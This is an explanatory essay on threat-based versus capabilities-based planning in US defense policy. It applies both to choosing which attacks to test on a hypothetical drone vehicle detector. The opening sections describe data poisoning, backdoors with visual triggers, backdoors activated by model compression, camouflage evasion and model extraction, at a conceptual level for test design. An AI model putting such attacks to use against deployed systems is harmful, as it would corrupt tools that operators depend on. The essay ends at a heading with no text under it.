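# Capabilities-based and threat-based planning as rules for choosing which attacks on military AI to test

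## What are the two planning models, and what does it mean to attack military AI?

Threat-based planning and capabilities-based planning are two ways to decide what a military should prepare for. Under threat-based planning, a defense ministry prepares for what it expects a named adversary to do, usually in one specified scenario. Under capabilities-based planning, it prepares, within a limited budget, for the range of things adversaries could do, without settling which adversary will do them. Both approaches concern forces and weapons, but teams that test military machine-learning systems face a similar decision on a smaller scale, because they know of more attacks than they have time and money to try.

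The surplus is large. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported more than 11,354 papers on attacks and defenses on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, catalogs known attack methods in ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the security-training company CyberDefenders, lists the May 2026 edition as having roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 additions from a single project and a move to monthly releases. Much of that growth concerns chatbots and software agents, so a team with a narrower system can exclude some entries.

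Striking entries off the list still leaves too many attacks to test, because one technique can have a vast number of variants. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the trigger is an eight-by-eight patch of black or white pixels, it can take 2⁶⁴ forms, or about 18 billion billion. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies study of testing for the US Air Force, calls it intractable to test against every possible trigger. It adds that Air Force testers cannot check for every possible computer break-in either. A test team therefore needs a rule for choosing which attacks to test.

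### A fictional drone detector

A hypothetical example is an object detector that finds vehicles in video from a surveillance drone. The software processes one frame at a time and returns a box around each vehicle, a label such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score. The system is made of ordinary parts.

To build the drone's vehicle-detection model, the Air Force collects video frames from past flights and adds some public aerial imagery. A contractor's staff draw a box around every vehicle and label it. Engineers download a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained on general images, and continue training it on the labeled frames. They keep some frames out of training to measure accuracy. Finally, they compress the model to run on the drone's small onboard computer.

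Once the detector is deployed, an analyst on the ground watches the boxes appear and decides what to report. The detector may also be part of a larger system, such as the National Academies committee's example of one that fixes and targets objects for a weapon. Every few months, new footage from the field goes back to the contractor, and the engineers retrain the model on it.

### Where the attacks enter

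An adversary can interfere at nearly every point in that cycle, starting with the data. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a simple form called label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on chosen examples. A bribed employee at the contractor could label several thousand trucks as cars, and the detector would learn the wrong boundary between them.

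An adversary can poison training data without having a person inside the contractor's office. If it knows that the drone films a certain road, it can park oddly camouflaged vehicles there and wait for the footage to reach the next round of training. The contractor's staff would label the frames in good faith. Researchers call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies or alters the examples but has no control over the labels.

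Some poisoning shows up in routine tests. If the flipped labels lower the detector's overall accuracy, the engineers will see the drop on the frames they held back, provided those frames are labeled correctly. A backdoor is harder to find because the detector behaves normally until the trigger appears. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained a model to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small yellow square was stuck to it. In the drone example, the trigger might be an orange square on a truck's roof. The adversary slips frames with orange squares into the training data to teach the detector to ignore those trucks, then later paints the same square on real trucks. The usual backdoor requires the attacker to act twice in this way, and Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control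 of both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

Whoever supplies the pretrained model can also plant a backdoor by altering its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, before the engineers download it. Smith and Ingram also cite research on object detectors in which the small changes that compression makes to a model triggered the backdoor. A test team that examined only the full-size model on a laboratory computer could approve a detector that misbehaves once it is on the drone.

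After deployment the adversary can attempt an evasion attack, which changes what the model sees so that it gives a wrong output. The model itself stays as the engineers built it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out the standard research version in mathematical form. Let *x* be an image, *y* the correct answer, *f* the model and *A*(*x*) the attacker's altered image. The attack succeeds when

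*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*, while ‖*A*(*x*) − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the alteration to at most ε, so the new image stays close to the original. A truck crew on the ground cannot edit pixels inside the drone, so it has to change the scene. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, reproduces MITRE's entry on such physical countermeasures, which covers printed patterns, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and lamps that disrupt the sensor. Successful camouflage makes the detector miss a vehicle, while a decoy makes it report one that isn't there.

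In model theft, which researchers often call model extraction, the adversary copies the detector without changing its output. It submits many images, records the answers and trains a copy that gives the same ones. It could also recover a crashed drone and read the parameters off the onboard computer. The copy is useful mainly because the adversary can test camouflage patterns on it in private, as often as it likes, before painting any trucks.

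An intruder on the contractor's network can also use ordinary hacking to change labels, swap the model file or slow the detector down. Smith and Ingram think such intrusions are often more practical than the mathematical attacks for anyone who already has access.

### Capability, intent and knowledge

Military intelligence distinguishes an adversary's capability, which is what it is able to do, from its intent, which is what it wants or has decided to do. An army with paint, netting and a few engineers has the capability to put patterned covers on its trucks. Whether it will go to the trouble, when it could move the trucks at night or shoot down the drone, depends on its intent.

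In machine learning, an attacker's capability depends heavily on what it can access or control. Vassilev and colleagues divide capability into six parts. The attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs that the model receives in use, or the source code, or it may be able to query the model and see the answers. The sixth part, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker cannot set the labels on training examples. For the drone detector, a corrupt labeler controls both training data and labels. People who stage scenes under the drone's flight path influence the training data but don't control the labels, and a truck crew controls only part of what the camera sees.

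Attacks also differ in how much the adversary knows about the model. An adversary designs a white-box attack with full knowledge of the model, including its structure, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no access to the model's internals when designing the attack, though it may be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when the adversary knows which pretrained model the engineers downloaded but has never seen the finished detector.

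An adversary with white-box knowledge can calculate which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error, then change all the pixels accordingly at once. Without that knowledge, it has to submit one altered image after another to find the point at which the answer flips. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and that testers run them chiefly to see how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. They call black-box attacks the most practical kind. An adversary can also know a system well but have little control over its inputs. An army that has captured a drone, for example, may know everything about the detector but be able to influence it only by changing how its own vehicles look.

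Access, knowledge and resources together determine a feasible set, meaning the attacks that a stated class of adversary could carry out, whether or not it intends to.

### Two rules for choosing tests

Threat-based planning starts with a named enemy and usually a specified war. Planners write down the place, the warning time and the forces on each side, estimate what the enemy will do, and build forces that can defeat it.

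Capabilities-based planning begins with uncertainty about who the enemy will be. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) reports finding no official government definition and borrows one from the RAND analyst Paul Davis. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within an economic framework that forces choices. The economic framework matters because Davis expressly rules out a blank check to prepare for anything conceivable. The US Department of Defense announced a shift to this approach in 2001.

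Davis and the Pentagon were writing about military forces. No published procedure appears to apply the comparison to tests of machine-learning systems, so the two rules that follow are extrapolated from force planning.

A team using the threat-based rule would identify the adversary that the drone detector is most likely to face, and on which mission. It would then ask intelligence analysts which attacks that adversary will probably attempt, rank those attacks by likelihood and potential harm, and test from the top of the list until the money ran out.

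A team using the capabilities-based rule would start by describing a class of adversary, such as "any state that can buy commercial drones, hire machine-learning engineers and reach a contractor's staff", and then work out the feasible set for that class. Because that set would still be too large to test in full, the team would choose attacks from it based on the harm each could do and the variety of weaknesses the tests would expose. It would not drop an attack just because no country had shown an interest in it.

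The ranking in the threat-based rule usually takes the form of a likelihood-consequence score. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it will occur, without fixing what the function is. Raff and colleagues use the simplest version and multiply the probability of an attack by its cost. Suppose that attack A has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost 10 units of loss if it succeeded, while attack B has a 2 percent chance and would cost 60. The numbers are made up, and the arithmetic is

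A: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0; B: 0.02 × 60 = 1.2.

A team with money for one test would choose A. If an analyst then raised the chance of B from 2 percent to 4 percent, B would score 2.4 and move ahead of A. Most of the difficulty is in estimating likelihood.

That estimate already includes capability and intent. On NIST's five-point scale, as Rolling Thunder Security summarizes it, an assessor gives the top rating when an attack is almost certain and the adversary's capability, intent and targeting are all very strong. A team that follows the capabilities-based rule can judge capability and use the loss figures, but it has little basis for assigning a number to intent because it has chosen not to settle who the adversary is.

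Users of either rule can get some evidence from the ATLAS catalog. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalog's editors grade a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (where testers play the adversary) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The grades cover all attackers, so a "realized" grade shows that somebody once had both the capability and the intent, but not how likely a particular army is to try the same thing on a particular drone.

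### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" causes confusion because planners use it for both their own side and the adversary's. Davis uses it to mean one's own general potential to deal with many different problems. The *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of 2001, which announced the Pentagon's shift, explains the new approach in terms of the capabilities an adversary might employ. The two uses are connected in practice, since planners survey what adversaries could do to decide what their own forces must be able to do. But "we plan on the basis of capabilities" is ambiguous unless the speaker says whose capabilities are meant.

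In testing, too, "capabilities" can mean the attacker's or the defender's. The six capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list all belong to the attacker, but an engineer who speaks of the detector's capabilities means its ability to find vehicles in fog, in snow or under netting. When a red team drapes patterned netting over a row of trucks and flies the drone past, the netting represents the adversary's capability, and the share of trucks the detector still finds measures the Air Force's.

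## How did the Pentagon move from threats to capabilities, and how far has it moved back?

### One enemy, then two

For most of the Cold War, the Pentagon planned its conventional forces against a single enemy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) dates this practice from Robert McNamara's arrival as defense secretary in 1961. The Soviet Union served as a bounding threat, an adversary so large that forces able to meet it should be able to meet any other. A planner with enough tanks and aircraft to stop a Soviet offensive in Germany could assume that a smaller army elsewhere would be easier to deal with, and so didn't have to study it. *Threats or Capabilities?* calls this point-scenario planning, because it fixed the enemy, the place and the assumptions of one particular war.

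Nuclear planning was less rigid. In *Capabilities-Based Planning*, a US Army War College paper, Walker (2005) describes how McNamara restructured the nuclear force in the 1960s. His analysts compared alternative forces by the damage each would inflict and the damage the United States would still suffer, under several scenarios because they could not be sure how a war would unfold. McNamara then canceled major weapons programs over the objections of the service chiefs. Walker treats this as capabilities-based planning under an older name, but the resemblance is only partial, because the analysts had little doubt about who the enemy would be.

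After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, planners measured US forces by their ability to fight two large regional wars at about the same time, one against Iraq and the other against North Korea. They modeled these wars on the Gulf War of 1991, which the Pentagon had not expected. At Dick Cheney's Senate confirmation hearing for defense secretary in March 1989, he and the senators discussed possible threats, but nobody mentioned Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

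Sources disagree on whether the two-war standard was still threat-based planning. An unnamed senior defense official quoted in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* (Garamone, 2001) called the thinking of the 1990s "scenario-based, threat-based planning". But in *American Strategy*, a study for the Army War College, Metz (2000) says strategists had already moved to mainly capabilities-based methods in the early 1990s, around the time they adopted the regional-war standard. USNI's *Capability-Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) also dates the start of the shift to the Soviet collapse. By September 2000, when Metz was writing, some analysts wanted to go back to planning against existing threats.

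Metz is the more reliable source on this point. He wrote a year before the Pentagon announced its new approach, whereas the unnamed official was promoting a change and had reason to make the old way look uniform. The two accounts are also compatible. Metz mentions weapons programs that the Pentagon justified by a hypothetical "near peer competitor", a rival almost as strong as the United States that nobody could yet identify. Planners could work out how many divisions they needed against Iraq and North Korea while designing some new equipment for an unidentified enemy. If so, the Pentagon's practice began to change several years before its declared policy did.

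### The 2001 Review

Declared policy changed with the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy report that Congress required every four years. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's staff had been working on it since March. By June, the official in Garamone's article was saying that lists of possible enemies didn't matter, because planners could forecast threats such as terrorism, ballistic missiles and cyberwarfare without knowing who would use them.

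The Pentagon sent the Review to Congress on September 30, 2001, as its news service reported two days later in *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (Garamone, 2001). The USNI essay wrongly says the release came days before the September 11 attacks. But Rumsfeld wrote in the foreword that his department had largely completed the Review before the attacks, so they did not produce the new approach.

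In the Review, the United States Department of Defense explained the change by saying that the country "cannot know with confidence" which states or other groups will threaten its vital interests decades from now, but can anticipate the capabilities that an adversary might use. The department claimed this uncertainty only about the long term, and it promised to keep meeting its existing commitments in Northeast and Southwest Asia while it built a different force for later.

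Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, put the point more simply that November, saying that the Pentagon did not know who might threaten the country, or when or where, but had some sense of what the threat might be and how it might arrive (Garamone, 2001, *Wolfowitz Addresses Changing Defense Priorities*). He also said that the United States could not possibly defend against every threat.

The Pentagon still planned for two wars but stopped tying them to two particular places. Wolfowitz told the Senate Armed Services Committee in October that US forces would be able to defeat aggressors in any two of four critical areas at overlapping times. The Review lists four regions that the United States wanted to keep out of hostile hands: Europe, Northeast Asia, the East Asian coast, and the Middle East with Southwest Asia. In one of the two wars, the president could order a decisive victory, up to invading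 the enemy's country and replacing its government.

In practice, little changed at first. The Pentagon kept about 1.4 million people in uniform, 18 Army divisions, 12 aircraft carriers and 88 Air Force fighter squadrons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War* (2001). Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate committee, told Wolfowitz that the Review seemed "full of decisions deferred". Wolfowitz answered that changes to programs and budgets would begin with the fiscal 2003 budget request. The Brookings commentary *Rumsfeld's Defence Vision* says the Review was hardly a "radical document".

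Officials had been looking for cuts in personnel and equipment but gave up the search after September 11, so the unchanged numbers don't prove that the new approach was empty. Still, keeping the numbers the same suggests that officials thought a force built for two named wars was adequate for unnamed ones. The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, noted the Pentagon's conclusion that existing forces could generally carry out the new strategy at moderate operational risk. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more analysis of possible wars before treating that conclusion as confirmed.

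### The Aldridge study and JCIDS

The new approach had more effect on how the Pentagon decided what to buy. Under the old process, each service developed its own view of future war and tested its proposals against its own scenarios. Walker reports that those scenarios often left out what the other services would contribute. An Army planner who left out the Air Force, for example, would find that the Army needed more artillery. The Pentagon tried to fit the proposals together only at the end, when it was writing the budget, and Rumsfeld called the result "a train wreck".

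In March 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Pete Aldridge, who had been the Pentagon's acquisition chief, to lead a study of how the department identified and met its needs. The Aldridge study of 2004 accepted that the old system had suited a time when one known enemy dominated all the others and planners could predict it years ahead, but argued that the system no longer suited a country that couldn't say who its next adversary would be or where. Aldridge's team wanted the secretary and the regional commanders to set priorities at the start, so that the services would build to a common plan.

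In June 2003, without waiting for the study, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued the instruction that created the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). It became the main process the armed forces used to justify new equipment.

Under JCIDS, staff officers looked for gaps in capability. Suppose a plan for future operations requires tracking trucks that move at night under cloud. The officers first write down the task, its conditions and the standard to meet, such as how many trucks and how quickly. Next they compare the task with what current and planned drones, satellites and radars can do. They may find a gap, or they may find two services paying for the same coverage. Finally, they look for ways to fill any gap. Better training or a different organization might be enough. If not, they write an Initial Capabilities Document to tell acquisition officials that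 the forces need a new program.

Planners account for the enemy through scenarios, which specify the cloud cover and who is shooting at the drones. Capabilities-based planners wanted a wide range of scenarios, whereas their predecessors had used a few. They also wanted all the services to use the same scenarios and performance data, so that an Army drone could be compared fairly with an Air Force drone. Walker lists this shared set of scenarios among the work that remained in 2005. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were introducing similar planning processes.

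By the middle of the decade, practice had changed mostly in procedure. Most members of the boards that ran the JCIDS analyses had other full-time jobs. The joint and service task lists contained about 1,700 tasks in total, and several offices were working on competing ways to group them. In May 2004, congressional auditors complained that the Pentagon's multiyear spending plan had no link to capabilities. The department replied that it did not intend to build one into the plan and would use other tools. Walker notes that nobody had yet written the definitions needed to sort the budget by capability. Officials could therefore describe a gap in detail but could not add up what they already spent in that area.

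### Gates and the return of named adversaries

Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld in December 2006, turned planning back toward known enemies. The 2009 editorial quotes his preference for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". Planners for the Quadrennial Defense Review then under way relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly, and critics said Rumsfeld had shortchanged the troops fighting them to buy advanced weapons for wars that might never happen.

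Spending followed, with Gates planning to add some 20,000 soldiers to the Army while the Air Force held its fighter fleet level and moved toward drones and propeller-driven aircraft. Gates changed which scenarios took priority and which weapons got money, but he worked within JCIDS, the requirements process that Rumsfeld's Pentagon had built around capabilities. It stayed in place for another 16 years. The editors therefore go too far when they call the change a "more or less explicit abandonment" of Rumsfeld's policy. Their magazine is published by an association that supports the Air Force, which stood to lose from Gates's priorities.

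The Pentagon also took time to settle on a main enemy. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the Obama administration's 2014 Review described Russia and China as possible partners as well as threats. After Russia occupied Crimea, the administration ranked Russia as the top threat, followed by China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism.

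The first Trump administration centered declared policy on great-power rivals in its 2018 National Defense Strategy, which replaced the Quadrennial Defense Review. CSIS quotes its statement that "interstate strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary national security concern". The strategy gave China and Russia equal top priority. Elbridge Colby, its principal author, said that the change would require a fundamental shift in planning and investment. The United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* explains that the change meant giving lower priority to terrorists, insurgents, Iran and North Korea. It also meant assuming that US forces could sustain a war with only one major power, in one theater, at a time. The Pentagon was now planning for one war instead of two, but that war would be harder than either of the old regional wars. The Biden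 administration kept the general approach in 2022 and moved China ahead of Russia, calling China the "pacing threat", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its own progress.

Meanwhile the armed forces kept using JCIDS, a requirements process created when the Pentagon declined to name its adversaries. For seven years, the Pentagon had this process alongside a strategy that named them.

### The end of JCIDS

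On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) reports that a senior service official confirmed the memo. The copy on the department's website, Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), has the same title as the August memo but is dated November 7. The memo gives the Joint Staff 120 days to rescind the JCIDS manuals. Each service again approves most of its own requirements, a power that had been held jointly for 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

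The stated reason was speed. The memo contains no criticism of planning around capabilities, and it directs officials to keep ranking "capability gaps". The complaints that Breaking Defense collected were about bureaucracy. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said that the council of senior officers that ran JCIDS had "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". Eric Felt, a former Air Force space official, said that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS.

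In place of JCIDS, the same council now annually ranks what the memo calls Key Operational Problems. A new engineering office works on the top-ranked problems with industry and runs experiments. It reports to a new board under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the board recommends what to fund. The money comes from a reserve that the Pentagon holds back from the general budget, starting with the fiscal year 2027 cycle.

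This arrangement probably brings named adversaries closer to decisions about equipment. Under the memo, the problems are to come from the National Defense Strategy, the armed forces' shared concept of how they will fight, and related guidance. If the strategy puts China first among foreign powers, an officer who wants money from the reserve has good reason to describe a problem that China poses. This is an inference from the memo's wording, and the ranked list would be better evidence.

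Ending JCIDS may bring back the problem that Rumsfeld complained about. The service official who confirmed the memo said that removing this review step would speed up some requirements, but that the step had been important for rigor because it let the joint force see what each service was building. For example, the official said, small drones that the Army buys with the Pacific in mind may lack the range that commanders there need.

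The new process has begun but is unfinished. According to MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing prepared for a military medical symposium, it took effect under that name on January 15, 2026, with "Joint Operational Problems" at its center. In the middle of the year, the Air Force was still using temporary rules, the U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), which apply until it finishes its permanent directives and guidebooks.

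### What the 2026 strategy plans against

Hegseth issued the current strategy, the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), on January 23, 2026. Its section on threats covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea one by one. The department's first priority is defending the US homeland, and its second is deterring China. The department will concentrate on Islamic terrorist groups that have both the "capability and intent" to strike the United States. A planner who followed that rule strictly would give little attention to a group that could attack but had shown no wish to, the kind of group planners were supposed to worry about under the 2001 Review.

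The old question of planning for two wars is now discussed as the "simultaneity problem", the possibility that several opponents will attack at once, either by agreement or because one of them sees an opportunity. To address it, the department plans to have allies take the lead in Europe, the Middle East and Korea, with limited American help. CSIS interprets this as the two-conflict standard with allies responsible for the second conflict.

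The Pentagon may also have a point scenario again. CSIS cites reports that classified guidance from March 2025 made the department's "sole pacing scenario" a Chinese seizure of Taiwan while the US also defends its homeland. The public strategy does not mention Taiwan. If the reports are right, the Pentagon is again measuring itself against one war with a known enemy in a known place. China would still differ from the Soviet Union as a bounding threat. Cold War planners assumed that a force able to beat the Soviets could handle everyone else, whereas the 2026 strategy relies on allies to handle much of the rest.

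Some of the thinking of 2001 remains. The department wants to be able to strike targets anywhere in the world from US soil. It also plans a missile shield, Golden Dome, to stop large barrages and other advanced aerial attacks, without specifying who would launch them. A president could use either capability against an adversary that is not on the list.

Deployments have not closely followed the order of priorities. The homeland ranks first, but CSIS estimates that the homeland missions the administration added or expanded, such as border security, occupy less than 1 percent of military personnel. By the end of 2025, during the confrontation with Venezuela, about 38 percent of the Navy's strength at sea was in the Caribbean, which earlier strategies mentioned only in passing.

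## What does capabilities-based planning require, and is it opposed to threat-based planning?

The 2001 Review set out the principle of capabilities-based planning without a method for carrying it out. Many analysts had practiced the approach for years without necessarily knowing it had a name, and Davis thanked them in his April 2002 book for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The book proposed a five-step procedure for getting from a list of possible wars to a ranked list of things to buy.

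### From possible wars to shared missions

Davis begins with what he calls name-level scenarios, which describe a war only by a title and leave out the circumstances that determine how hard it would be. His list has 15 entries and covers only forces the United States sends abroad. Some entries name an aggressor: Iraq invades Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, China attacks Taiwan, Russia threatens or invades the Baltic states. Others are generic, such as an intervention in the "next Kosovo", partly so that planners don't have to label a country as a future enemy. He values the list mainly for stretching the imagination.

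In the second step, planners identify the missions that those wars have in common. Davis reduces 15 scenarios to seven missions, including halting an invasion quickly, destroying vehicles that carry missiles with mass-casualty weapons, and attacking terrorist strongholds. He leaves out a great deal on purpose, because he expects the armed services to develop most capabilities without prompting. It would be silly, he writes, for a defense secretary to spend time urging the Air Force to be able to win control of the air. He also wants planners to describe missions rather than equipment, because a service can buy more communications bandwidth without anyone knowing whether it helps to stop an army.

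The third step is to define the range of conditions under which each mission might take place. Davis sorts the conditions into six groups:

- the political setting, including allies and warning time
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions, such as how fast an army moves

The standard of success is a seventh, because halting an army early is a different task from halting it eventually. One named war therefore covers a very large number of possible wars.

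Davis thought the Pentagon had made little progress on this step. Planners in the 1990s set their two regional wars on different terrain, made the enemy armies larger than the real ones, and assumed that this covered the hard cases. But a scenario that is hard in one respect is often easy in another. Preparing a huge army gives the other side warning, and standard scenarios could also include well-stocked bases close to the fighting. A smaller army that attacked without warning, far from any such base, might beat a force that had passed the supposed worst case.

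### Halting an invading army

Davis's main example is a mission to stop an armored invasion with air and missile attacks alone. He sets a goal of halting the army within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. Five conditions largely decide the outcome, and he gives each two values.

| Condition | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Army's average speed | 35 km a day | 70 km a day |
| Armored vehicles to destroy before it halts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
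| Delay before aircraft can get past air defenses | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vehicles each aircraft destroys per day | 8 | 4 |
| Aircraft, or their equivalent in missiles, on the first day | 200 | 100 |

The fourth step is to assess each option across the whole range, here 32 combinations. Davis finds the goal feasible but challenging, because several things have to go right together. Simple arithmetic with his figures shows why. At 35 km a day, the army covers 175 km in five days, so with a five-day delay the goal is lost before any aircraft attack, however many are available. If the army moves at 70 km a day and the delay is one day, the aircraft have about ten hours to attack while it covers the remaining 30 km. In that time, 200 aircraft destroying eight vehicles a day each would destroy only about 700, and they need to destroy at least 1,000.

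The figure of 1,000 vehicles is consistent with different enemies. It could stand for a fifth of a five-division army whose troops give up easily, or half of a two-division army that fights hard. The requirement to get past air defenses also leaves the choice of weapon open. Planners could destroy the defenses, fly stealth aircraft or fire from beyond the defenses' range.

This step gives planners a map of the conditions in which each option does well, badly or somewhere in between. Davis uses such a map to judge a proposed force that could deploy at short notice. He asks how many more situations it would let the United States handle, rather than how many kilometers it would save in the standard war.

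With more conditions and more values, 32 cases become thousands or millions, too many for analysts to explore systematically with a large, detailed simulation. Davis recommends simple models with about a dozen variables for the broad search, then detailed simulations and war games to check that the simple models have not left out something important. The National Academies committee that studied the Navy's planning in 2005 also wanted analysts to use relatively simple models for most of the work and add detail in a few places.

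### Choosing within a budget

The fifth step is to compare options for different missions, and Davis says flatly that nobody can do this rigorously. He offers a scorecard to structure the argument, with made-up figures. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 in four categories: two classes of war, the management of the armed forces, and the effect on allies and adversaries. The existing force scores 5 throughout. A package of small precision bombs gets 7, 5, 5 and 7, and the weighted total is

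(1/3 × 7) + (1/6 × 5) + (1/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 7) ≈ 6.2.

An extra squadron of F-22 fighters has the same total score. The bombs rank higher because they cost $50 million and the squadron costs $600 million, which gives them effectiveness-to-cost ratios of 123 and 10. A large surveillance and communications package scores higher than either, at 7.0, but it costs $2 billion and ranks last with a ratio of 4.

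These ratios make cheap options look better than they are, because Davis divides the whole score, including the 5 points that the existing force already has, by the cost. Dividing only the improvement by the cost narrows the gaps but leaves his six options in the same order.

The weights matter more, since they come from judgment. Davis suggests repeating the exercise from about three reasonable points of view. One might be that of an official who cares most about readiness today, and another that of an official who worries about a major war in the future. An option that ranks near the top each time is a safe purchase. In exercises he has seen, a dull item, such as spare parts for transport aircraft, turned out to be so valuable that officials would have been embarrassed not to fund it.

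### Two uses of probability

Davis rejects one use of probability but wants planners to speak of odds when they assess a mission, because no force can be certain of success. The aim is to make success as likely as the circumstances allow. Ground commanders already think this way. They learn that attacking a prepared defense with a three-to-one advantage is roughly break-even, and they look for about six to one if they want to win with small losses.

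But he does not think the probability of a war can settle how much capability to buy, even when planners combine it with the war's consequences. The probability is often low because the United States is ready to fight. Suppose analysts put the chance of an invasion at 1 percent while American aircraft are stationed nearby. If officials withdraw the aircraft because the chance is so low, they remove one of the reasons it was low. Anyone who ranks dangers by a score that combines likelihood and consequence can make the same mistake, unless they re-estimate the likelihood for each option.

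Davis's own method does not exclude a case at the start for being improbable, but judgments about likelihood can still affect the final result. His scorecard gives one class of war twice the weight of the other. He leaves the reasons for such weights to the judgment of senior officials, and an official who thought one kind of war much more likely would presumably give it more weight.

### The "red herring"

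Many writers contrast capabilities-based planning with threat-based planning, but Davis calls this contrast a "red herring" because planners of both kinds worry about threats. He writes that nobody seriously proposes to spend nearly $400 billion a year, the defense budget at the time, on insurance against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. He opposes relying on a bounding threat represented by one or two point scenarios.

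He describes the bounding threat as a "trick" that worked because the Soviet Union could challenge the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Iraq and North Korea did not pose varied enough threats to serve the same purpose. In 1990 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had suggested using generic eastern and western wars instead, but Les Aspin, defense secretary from 1993, rejected such scenarios as too abstract.

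Davis concedes that planners need specific scenarios, because people think harder and more creatively about a war that is real or obviously close to a real one. Problems arise when a scenario meant as an illustration becomes the standard that every program has to meet.

Other writers largely agree. The National Academies committee blamed the failings of threat-based planning more on its point scenarios than on its use of threats. Tagarev and Ivanova, in a study of defense planning under uncertainty, treat threat-based planning as typical when a single scenario dominates. At the next level of uncertainty, planners choose a set of scenarios and look for forces that can meet all of them. Kathleen Hicks, a former Pentagon official, wrote in CSIS's *Bad Idea* (2017) that this was a "largely false debate", because the approaches differ only in the range of threats they examine. She led the development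 of the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, according to The Cipher Brief's biographical page, *Kathleen Hicks*. In that review, planners under Gates returned to scenarios about specific countries, so she had no obvious reason to defend Rumsfeld's vocabulary.

The argument works if threat-based planning means planning for one or two wars, but less well if it means preparing for what a named adversary is expected to do. If two planners have the same 15 scenarios but can each prepare for only five, one might keep the five most likely wars and the other the five that make the most varied demands. Both have studied threats and neither depends on a point scenario, yet they will probably buy different forces. Hicks comes close to this point when she says that the debate obscures a better question, which is how to divide money between gaps that planners can already see and needs that may appear later.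 The remaining disagreement is over how planners should choose among threats when they cannot prepare for all of them.

### Unclear terms

The Pentagon made the debate worse by adopting capabilities-based planning without officially defining it. In 2004 its staff did agree to define "capability" as an ability to achieve a desired effect, under specified standards and conditions, by combining means and ways to perform a set of tasks. That definition covers almost everything a military does. An officer could apply it to closing a strait, to laying mines or to the ships that lay them, and it was still unclear whether the capabilities were the enemy's or America's.

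In the first half of 2006, the Institute for Defense Analyses was still studying how to write an instruction for implementing capabilities-based planning. In an article on the method, Young called it popular but "little understood" and described the writing about it as "modest at best".

Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, suspected a motive behind the vagueness of the term "capabilities-based planning". In remarks quoted by USNI News, she took it to mean that officials no longer knew who the enemy was but still wanted "really big weapons programs".

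The charge of vagueness applies more to the Pentagon's documents than to Davis's work, since analysts can check whether a force would halt an army within 100 km and how many days it would take to get past air defenses. Burke's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because once planners accept that many wars are possible, a service can find one to justify almost any weapon. Under Davis's method, an expensive weapon that helps only in rare circumstances should rank low. He suggests that some F-22s might be critical in the first days of a war, but that buying more would add little for the money because the rest of the force would have arrived by then.

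That safeguard depends on honest scoring, and he admits that contested cases need an "objective and powerful organization" to control the analysis. Even honest analysts would have trouble dividing costs between missions, such as the price of a drone that both watches and strikes.

### The war at hand and public support

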